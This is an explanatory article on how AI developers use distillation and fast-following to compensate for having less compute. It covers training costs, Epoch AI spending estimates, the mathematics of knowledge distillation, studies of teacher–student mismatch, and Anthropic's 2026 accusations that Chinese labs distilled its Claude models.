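# Distillation and fast-following as substitutes for frontier AI compute

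## What distillation and fast-following are meant to replace

Distillation and fast-following are two ways for an AI developer with limited computing power to keep pace with developers that have far more. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In fast-following, it reproduces a method or capability soon after someone else has shown that it works. Both became publicly controversial after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, and again in 2026, when the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. American companies and academic groups use both methods too.

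The industry uses "compute" to mean computing power, including the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres and electricity that support them. Whether a shortcut can replace compute depends on what developers use compute for, which depends on how they build a model.

### How a developer trains a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each token is to come next in a text.

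Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model predicts each token in turn across a very large amount of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training in much the same way, but on a far smaller set of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. People can write those answers or another model can generate them, so this is the natural stage to introduce distillation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, puts its fine-tuning set at 20 billion tokens in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects.

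In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs. A program or another model scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating rollouts takes most of the compute in RL, and according to Interconnects, the model being trained has to generate them itself. Developers refer to supervised fine-tuning and RL together as post-training.

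### What compute buys

Developers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into dollars with a short formula:

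cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. One estimate for the Nvidia H800, a chip common in China, uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 per cent and $2, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $12 million to $56 million, so dollar figures for a training run should be treated with some caution even when the FLOP count is right.

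That sum covers only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before that run, a developer experiments at various scales to find out which ideas work, generates synthetic data (text that models write for training), and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

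To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu used the accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese developers that had to publish their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Zhipu, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to estimate. Final runs would take a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

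Labs also use compute for inference, which is running a finished model for its users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leans further towards research. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent went to serving customers and at least 66 per cent to training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

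A follower must still serve its own users and pay for a final training run, although distillation may let it use a smaller one. It can avoid some of the spending on experiments and data. If a rival has already found a method that works, the follower can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it, and if a rival sells access to a model that writes good training examples, the follower need not build such a model first. A company with OpenAI's 2024 proportions would have spent a tenth as much on research and development compute if it had paid only for final runs. More than three quarters of MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on research and development compute still went to things other than final runs.

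### What the two terms mean

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, they trained small models to match the output probabilities of large ones that were too expensive to serve to many users. In this original sense, now called knowledge distillation, the stronger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the model in training (the student) learns to match the whole list. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might put 90 per cent on "Canberra", 8 per cent on "Sydney" and almost nothing on "seven". The student learns from these probabilities both the right answer and that "Sydney" is a far more sensible mistake than "seven".

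In the looser sense now in common use, the student trains on text the teacher has written, so it sees only the answer "Canberra". Interconnects prefers to call this synthetic data. Outsiders normally reach a leading model through an API, a paid interface that takes a prompt and returns a response but not the full probabilities. A competitor without access to the teacher's parameters can therefore distil only in the looser sense. Companies' accusations against one another concern this kind of distillation.

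Much distillation is uncontroversial. Leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many teams use a strong model to clean up data they already have. Disputes arise when the teacher model belongs to someone else whose terms of use forbid using its outputs to train a competing model. Accusers call this "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation, but "unauthorised" is more neutral.

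A student model's developer buys tokens generated on the teacher's chips, so a company that cannot obtain its own chips can buy the output of someone else's. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and as less risky than a large cluster, because an API bill rises and falls with use while a cluster requires a big commitment in advance. The Olmo 3 team's experience gives an idea of what this can save. The team made synthetic data with far more computing capacity than it owned, using millions of chip-hours on a public supercomputer along with donated cloud credits.

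Fast-following transfers knowledge rather than text. A developer may learn how a rival did something from a published paper, a researcher who changed jobs, rumour, or close study of how the rival's model behaves. Sometimes it learns only that the thing can be done, which is enough for it to decide where to direct its effort. After OpenAI announced o1, the first model to gain a great deal from long written reasoning before each answer, several other developers had their own reasoning models within months. Fast-following and distillation overlap, and Denain and Wu count training on a leading model's outputs among the ways a lagging company finds out what works.

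### The size of the gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and the gap was even wider for OpenAI. The table shows Epoch AI's spending figures in millions of dollars. Because the two Chinese companies' accounts cover only part of the year, the table scales part-year figures up to twelve months.

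| Company | Months covered | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Total at an annual rate | Anthropic's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 | 1 |
| MiniMax | 9 | 142 | 38 | 240 | 28 |
| Zhipu | 6 | 183 | 9 | 384 | 18 |
| MiniMax and Zhipu together | | | | 624 | 11 |

The tenfold gap is for the two companies combined. Each alone faces a much larger gap, because neither has the other's chips. But serving customers does little to build the next model, and Anthropic's lead over the pair in research and development compute alone is about seven to one.

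The true multiple could be lower, because MiniMax and Zhipu may well have spent faster in the months their accounts leave out, and Zhipu's figure omits the cost of hardware it owns. It could also be higher. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, which would make the multiple nearly twelve. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation when one side has restricted access to the best chips. Ten is a fair round number for the gap facing a compute-poor developer, meaning one with roughly a tenth or less of a leader's compute budget.

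Spending on frontier compute is also rising. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Chinese developers have less money to keep up. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and American export controls restrict what they can buy.

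### The asymmetry test

Clever methods can make up for missing compute, up to a point. A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a developer with a threefold gain can do with one chip what used to take three. But a gain closes a gap only if it helps the compute-poor developer more than the compute-rich one, a condition that Epoch AI makes the centre of its analysis. In symbols:

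remaining gap = compute gap × (leader's gain ÷ follower's gain)

If a leader starts with a tenfold advantage over a follower and a new method gives both a threefold gain, the gap remains tenfold. If only the follower gets the threefold gain, the gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold. If the follower gains threefold and the leader gains 1.5-fold, the gap shrinks to fivefold. To close the gap, the follower's gain must be ten times the leader's.

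Two threefold gains available only to the follower would nearly close the compute gap, reducing it to a factor of 1.1, if the gains multiplied. But distillation and fast-following may not fully multiply, because they save some of the same experiments. The gap can also grow. If a leader quadruples its compute every year while a follower doubles its own, the gap doubles every year, which cancels a single threefold gain in about nineteen months.

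Most improvements are closer to the symmetrical case, because leading companies read the academic literature and can study the open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) that many Chinese developers publish. Some methods even give larger gains to developers that train with more compute. One is the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

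### Three routes for a compute-poor developer

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can try to out-innovate the leader, reproduce what the leader has done, or distil the leader's models. Only out-innovating could by itself put the developer ahead.

The case for out-innovating the leaders is that a company short of chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of them, whereas a leader whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more when such an idea fails. DeepSeek, for example, has produced well-regarded methods including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

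Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies with more compute to innovate faster. Most research compute goes to experiments, and testing whether an idea still works at scale often takes a lot of compute. Leading companies also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a difference of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute) and reasoning models all came out of Google and OpenAI. This record is suggestive, but both companies also had money and talent, so it can't show how much was due to compute. Some of these ideas may have needed little compute to discover.

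Reproducing and distilling are cheaper and more dependable, but both start from something the leader has already built. On their own, they can at best bring the follower to where the leader was when it released the model or method, and the leader moves on while the follower does its own training. Distillation is the more promising of the two under the asymmetry test. A leader distils its own models too, but it has to pay to build the teacher, while the follower gets to use a teacher it could not have afforded to build. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

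A distilled model occasionally outperforms its teacher. For a time Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, ranked ahead of its larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. It cites this as a reason not to assume that labs relying on distillation can never pass the American frontier, though it considers that unlikely. Anthropic had unrestricted access to Opus, which no outside distiller has. A follower can more realistically hope to catch up with less compute by copying and distilling, then use the compute it saves on an idea of its own.

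## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

The training step in distillation is routine supervised fine-tuning, and most of the work goes into making the examples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to test which choices matter when a small model learns from a larger model's written reasoning. In most of them, they changed one step in making the examples, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5.

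### From prompts to a tested student

The distiller first needs prompts. Guha and colleagues tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of math and 14 of science, including contest sites, forums and textbooks. The student trained on the best programming source scored 17.2 points higher on average than the one trained on the worst. Variety helped less than they expected, and a student trained on a mixture of sixteen programming sources scored about five points lower than one trained on only the best two. They also gained four to six points over random selection by keeping only the questions that a cheap model rated hardest or answered at the greatest length.

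For tasks that involve many steps and tools, such as web research, a distiller can measure difficulty directly. *SlimSearcher* (2026) ran every query four times and kept only those the model solved at least once but not every time, which removes trivial and impossible tasks.

Next the distiller sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the answers. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Guha and colleagues found that taking sixteen answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so a distiller can build a large dataset from fewer good prompts. Their final dataset had 1.2 million examples.

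The developer then checks the outputs. A program can run code against tests or compare a math answer with the known one, and a second model can judge the rest. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 fine-tuning examples for its R1 model, mostly by sampling from an earlier checkpoint of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones, and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. Correct answers can still be poor training material. DeepSeek had already found R1's output accurate but too long and badly formatted, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and had to balance it against clearer, more conventional answers.

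The evidence on whether checking the teacher's answers helps the student is mixed. Guha and colleagues tested several ways of filtering answers, and none worked better than leaving the wrong ones in. On math data, students averaged 41.6 after random filtering and 40.0 when a GPT model had verified the answers. But in *RARE* (2025), giving the teacher up to eight tries at each question raised 14 of 15 benchmark scores and left the other unchanged. These results may be compatible, because retrying replaces a wrong answer with a right one and keeps the question, while filtering discards hard questions along with the failed attempts. Filtering may also discard many sound steps in long solutions that end wrongly.

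Finally, the distiller fine-tunes the student and tests it. Guha and colleagues removed training examples that resembled the test questions, because memorised answers would inflate the student's score, and held back four benchmarks until the experiments were over. Their finished model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across twelve benchmarks. Testing each choice required new teacher answers and another fine-tuning run, at a cost that Guha and colleagues call prohibitive for many researchers. A follower that buys its teacher's outputs therefore still needs its own chips to find out which outputs are useful for training.

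### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into the probabilities that knowledge distillation uses. Hinton and colleagues add a temperature T to that conversion. If z(k) is the teacher's logit for token k, the teacher's probability for k is

q(k) = exp(z(k) ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(z(j) ÷ T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature flattens them. Suppose that the teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" has a vocabulary of only three words, and gives "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "seven" 0.02. At T = 2 the same logits give 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so the unlikely words count for more in training.

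The student has its own probabilities p(k), computed at the same temperature. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far they are from the teacher's:

KL(q‖p) = Σₖ q(k) × ln(q(k) ÷ p(k))

It is zero when the two lists match. The teacher does not change during training, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy

soft loss = −Σₖ q(k) × ln p(k)

which equals the divergence plus a constant. Hinton and colleagues also add a second, smaller term for the known right answer. They multiply the soft term by T², because raising the temperature shrinks its effect on the student by roughly that factor.

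The small probabilities that a model gives to wrong answers can carry a lot of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When it also learned to match the probabilities of a larger network, it made 74 errors, while the larger network made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After a correction for how rarely it guessed 3, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of 3 that the large network gave to images of other digits.

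### When only the chosen word is visible

A distiller who has only the teacher's text trains the student to give each token of that text a high probability. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

hard loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Researchers often call training on the other model's full probabilities "soft" distillation and training on its chosen tokens "hard" distillation, as *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, explains. Hard distillation uses the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning.

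The three-word example shows what the hard version loses. Suppose the teacher samples "Canberra" and two students each give that word a probability of 0.60.

| | Canberra | Sydney | seven | Hard loss | Soft loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Student A's main mistake is sensible and Student B's is absurd, but the hard loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for both, and only the soft loss differs. The two losses can also move the same logit in opposite directions. Each training step moves a word's logit by an amount proportional to the target probability minus the student's own. The teacher's soft target for "Sydney" is 0.08 and Student B's probability is 0.05, so the soft loss raises the word's logit. The hard target is zero, so the hard loss lowers it.

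More samples repair this. If the teacher answers the same prompt 100 times, it will write "Canberra" about 90 times, "Sydney" about 8 times and "seven" about twice. Averaged over those 100 answers, the hard loss is 0.60 for Student A and 0.72 for Student B, the same as the soft loss. In general, for N sampled answers,

−(1 ÷ N) × Σₙ ln p(answer n) → −Σ q(answer) × ln p(answer) as N grows

because each possible answer's share of the sample approaches the teacher's probability for it. The right-hand side is the soft loss over whole answers, summed over every answer the teacher could give. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, write their loss for whole sentences in this form, as an expectation over the teacher's outputs. Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, matching the teacher's answers also means matching its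 choice at each token along the way. The argument assumes that the distiller keeps everything the teacher writes. If it keeps only correct answers, the student approximates the teacher's successes, which may be a better target than the teacher as a whole.

Real answers are much too long to sample thoroughly. A vocabulary of only three words already allows 59,049 different ten-word answers. Even in translation, where the source sentence tightly constrains the output, the best German-to-English translations Kim and Rush could find with a simple search had on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability. Two samples of a long piece of reasoning soon diverge, and after that the distiller sees only one choice at each point. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) objects to this kind of training because many of the alternatives would have been equally valid. A large dataset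 partly compensates, because similar choices recur in many different examples.

Lacking the teacher's probabilities may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Kim and Rush found that a student trained on the teacher's translations did better on English to German than one trained on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and about equally well on Thai to English. In pretraining, the probabilities help a little. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 1.9 billion parameters averaged 45.4 on eight benchmarks after learning from a teacher's probabilities, against 44.2 after ordinary pretraining. A distiller limited to text can therefore expect to need more examples, but may still be able to train a strong student.

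### What an outsider can get from a closed model

The soft loss requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position of the text. Anyone who can run the teacher's parameters can compute these probabilities, but an API does not normally return them, so Interconnects describes the technical form of distillation as impossible with API models. The soft method is also simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies rarely do. Training on the teacher's text avoids that problem, because the student's own tokenizer can split the text again.

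A student also has more to learn from when its training text includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the working that leads up to the answer. DeepSeek's report includes a math problem whose answer is 12. The answer alone gives the student one or two tokens to learn from, and they don't show how to reach 12. With the trace, the student learns from every token of the working, including the steps where the teacher checks its result. The math examples in DeepSeek's fine-tuning set average about 6,100 tokens each.

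*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares students fine-tuned on long traces that revisit earlier steps with students fine-tuned on concise solutions. The two sets of answers covered the same 7,500 math problems and came from two teachers of equal size. A student with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0 on five math benchmarks after training on the long traces and 59.3 after training on the concise solutions. Differences like this explain why owners of leading models often hide the traces.

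### The teacher as cleaner, task writer and grader

A strong model can improve a weaker one without writing answers for it to imitate. According to Interconnects, the most common way is to clean up existing data, for example by turning a messy forum thread into a clean question and answer. This takes many tokens to produce a small amount of good training text, and many APIs can do it.

A model can also write the tasks. In the OpenThoughts experiments, student models did about as well on math benchmarks when trained on questions written by a model (58.8) as on questions written by people (58.5). The best science questions came from a model that extracted them from organic chemistry textbooks. Using a model this way saves the follower from paying experts to write thousands of problems, but the follower still needs reliable answers to them.

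The third job is grading. When no simple rule could mark an answer, DeepSeek gave its V3 model the question, a reference answer and the attempt, and asked for an analysis followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect. Verdicts like these can filter a dataset or serve as scores in reinforcement learning. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek was probably experimenting with rubrics but is unlikely to have used Claude to score a live training run, because its access was spread across so many accounts. Grading transfers less of the teacher's style than imitation does, because the student isn't trained to reproduce the teacher's text.

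### Codistillation

Codistillation originally meant training several models in parallel and penalising them when their predictions differ, as *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) describes. Researchers developed it to spread large training jobs over more machines, and *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) reports tests on language models. Meta adapted the idea for Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models. It distilled Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training when Maverick was released.

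According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta combined both kinds of target in a single loss:

loss = (1 − α) × hard loss + α × soft loss

Here the hard loss comes from the token that follows in the training text, and the soft loss comes from Behemoth's probabilities. The weight α sets the balance between them, and Meta changed it during training. Running a model of Behemoth's size over a pretraining dataset just to collect its predictions would take a great deal of compute. A teacher that is still in training already computes predictions for the text it reads, and codistillation uses those predictions as targets for much of the student's data. Meta had to produce extra targets only for data it added later.

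An outsider cannot easily codistill from another developer's model. It would need the teacher's full probabilities for the outsider's own pretraining text, but an API returns text that the teacher generates. It would also need access to the teacher before its owner had finished training it or begun selling it. A follower could instead run an open-weight teacher over its own data, but it would need enough chips to do so at enormous scale. Codistillation therefore fails the asymmetry test, because the developers that gain most from it are those that can already train a model as large as Behemoth.

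### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Access to an excellent teacher doesn't guarantee a good student. Lambert noted in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, which is why he treats distillation as a research problem.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had eleven teachers solve the same 5,000 math problems, fine-tuned five students separately on each teacher's solutions, and scored all 55 pairs on four math benchmarks. The table gives some of the results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

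| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 54.1 |

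A teacher with 4 billion parameters trained the two smaller students better than DeepSeek-R1 did, though R1 is more than 150 times its size. Guha and colleagues had similarly found QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, to be a better teacher than R1 for both code and math, although R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher than QwQ-32B on three harder benchmarks.

The 14B student scored about ten points lower with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, than with the best teachers. Yang and colleagues suggest that students learn less easily from the reasoning style of a distant model family. Qwen students may therefore do better with Qwen teachers, but a Llama student also scored only 15.2 with GPT-OSS-120B, against 28.2 with the small Qwen teacher. If the effect extends to closed models, a Chinese developer distilling an American model may get less from it than the model's own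 scores suggest. The experiment did not test this, because all eleven teachers were open-weight.

Yang and colleagues propose a way to pick a teacher without first fine-tuning a student. For each token of a teacher's solution, they record its surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives the token, and its rank in the student's predictions, where 1 is the most likely token. They then divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals. A low ratio marks a promising solution, one that the student would rarely have written but whose tokens still ranked near the top of its predictions. The ratio's average correlation with the students' final scores was 0.86, and computing it takes one pass through the text.

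*Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation can leave a student worse than it was before. The study fine-tuned nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, fell from 24 per cent on math benchmarks to about 6 per cent after 8,000 examples, and recovered only to 15 per cent after all 220,000. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50 to 45 per cent after 8,000 examples, but was well above 50 per cent after 16,000 and reached 66 per cent after 32,000.

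The small models seem to learn the style of long reasoning before the skill. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that included a pause to reconsider rose from under 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. The answers also grew much longer, and each extra step was another chance for error. On plain arithmetic problems, the 7B model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy dropped by 30 per cent.

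Li and colleagues found that students of 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short solutions than from long ones, and that a mixture of one long trace to every four short solutions worked better than either alone. A 3B student scored 45.9 when trained on the mixture and 40.3 when trained only on long traces. But reasoning can also be too short. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical scores, and the student's accuracy was 56.88 with the teacher that had learned to write shorter reasoning and 58.96 with the other.

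Most of these failures involve students far smaller than the models DeepSeek or its rivals release, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments the larger students recovered quickly with more data. A mismatch between teacher and student is probably a more serious worry for a company trying to reach the frontier. The company can test for a mismatch on a small sample before paying for millions of answers.

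## What distillation costs compared with training a frontier model

After choosing a teacher model, a distiller pays for the teacher's answers and for the computing time to train a student model on them. Both costs depend on the number of tokens. Few developers publish that number, so most estimates start with a guess about how long the answers are.

### How many tokens a distiller uses

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the most detailed count. The fine-tuning set for R1, which DeepSeek also used to train a series of smaller distilled models, holds 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Math and code account for three quarters of the examples but 92 per cent of the tokens, because those answers contain long working, while the general examples average only about 1,400 tokens. Anyone distilling reasoning therefore pays mainly for reasoning traces. Olmo 3's set of 20 billion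 tokens was nearly five times as large.

Much larger figures come from Anthropic's accusations of early 2026. The company counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, where an exchange is one prompt and its response, of any length. Lambert, in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 164 to 410 billion tokens for the two companies together, or 150 to 400 billion after his rounding. Epoch AI assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens for MiniMax alone and gets 100 billion. Exchanges this long are plausible for coding agents, which read files and tool results before each reply. If the exchanges were short chats of 1,000 tokens, the total for both companies would be only about 16 billion.

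On Lambert's assumption about the length of each exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek generated for itself when it made R1. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). At the same length per exchange, those would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

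### What the teacher's answers cost

Developers charge separately for input tokens (everything the customer sends, including files and the earlier conversation) and output tokens (everything the model writes). The distiller's bill is therefore

bill = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ share of answers kept

with the token counts taken over the answers it keeps. A distiller that throws away half of what it buys pays double for the rest.

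Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model when it made the first accusations. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million if all of them were output. The same number of tokens would cost less in agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with tools, because each new request sends the earlier steps again as input, which has a lower price. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. If the extracted exchanges had the same proportions, 23 billion of the 100 billion tokens would be output, and the total cost would be just under $1 million.

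The table applies both assumptions to the token counts above and adds a cheaper teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost $15 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Its figures are for a distiller that keeps every answer.

| Tokens | Comparable dataset | Opus 4.6, all output | Opus 4.6, coding-session mix | Sonnet 4.6, all output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 billion | DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set | $108,000 | $41,000 | $65,000 |
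| 20 billion | Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | $500,000 | $190,000 | $300,000 |
| 100 billion | Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax | $2.5 million | $960,000 | $1.5 million |
| 400 billion | Top of Lambert's range | $10 million | $3.8 million | $6 million |

A coding-session mix costs less but also provides less training material. Fine-tuning normally teaches the student to predict the response and uses the input only as context, so 100 billion tokens in this mix give it about 23 billion to learn from.

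Customers can pay less than the list price. Anthropic takes 50 per cent off for batch jobs, which it can run when it has spare capacity, and for most models it charges a tenth of the input price for text it has recently processed and stored. If four fifths of the input were stored text, as in a second version of Anthropic's example, 100 billion tokens of coding sessions would cost about $700,000 at Opus 4.6 prices.

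Prices have also fallen for stronger models. Claude Opus 4 cost $75 per million output tokens, and in late 2026 its successor Opus 5.5 cost $20. The more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40, so 100 billion output tokens from it would have cost $4 million, or $2 million as a batch job.

Nobody outside the companies knows what the alleged extraction cost. Lambert pointed out that Anthropic had not confirmed whether the accused developers used its API, its chat app or its coding tool, and tokens can be much cheaper through a flat subscription than through the API. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, describes proxy services that resell access to Claude to Chinese companies at prices the services set themselves. List prices are still useful for judging whether a developer could afford to distil openly.

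### The compute needed to train on them

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. As the model reads a token, it multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, because the software calculates one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass back to earlier layers. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network.

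training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens × passes through the data

V3's pretraining made one pass over 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI uses the same calculation and rounds the result to 3 × 10^24.

Fine-tuning the same model on 100 billion tokens takes 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.6 per cent of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 as a whole and at most 0.2 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Using 400 billion tokens would take about 2 per cent of R1's total. DeepSeek made two to three passes through its own training data when it trained its distilled models. With three passes, fine-tuning a student with V3's 37 billion active parameters on 4.3 billion tokens would take less than a thousandth of R1's total.

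Pretraining V3 took 180,000 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. At that rate, training on 100 billion tokens would take 18,000 chip-hours, or $36,000 at a rent of $2 an hour. Fine-tuning may use the chips less efficiently than a long pretraining run, but buying the teacher's answers at the full output price would cost about 70 times as much. A distiller with a limited budget should therefore worry much more about which answers it buys than about training time.

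### The very cheap models of early 2025

Two academic projects made distillation look very cheap. In January 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, a reasoning model fine-tuned on about 17,000 examples, with most of the reasoning taken from Alibaba's open-weight QwQ. Training took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the group put the cost at under $450. A few weeks later, a Stanford-led group released s1, which it trained for 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, using 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. That is about seven chip-hours, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

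Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already pretrained and tuned to follow instructions. Alibaba reported pretraining its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, the 6-FLOP rule gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3's pretraining used. Sixteen H100s running at their theoretical peak for 26 minutes could perform about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, so s1's own training used less than 1/100,000 of the compute behind the finished model.

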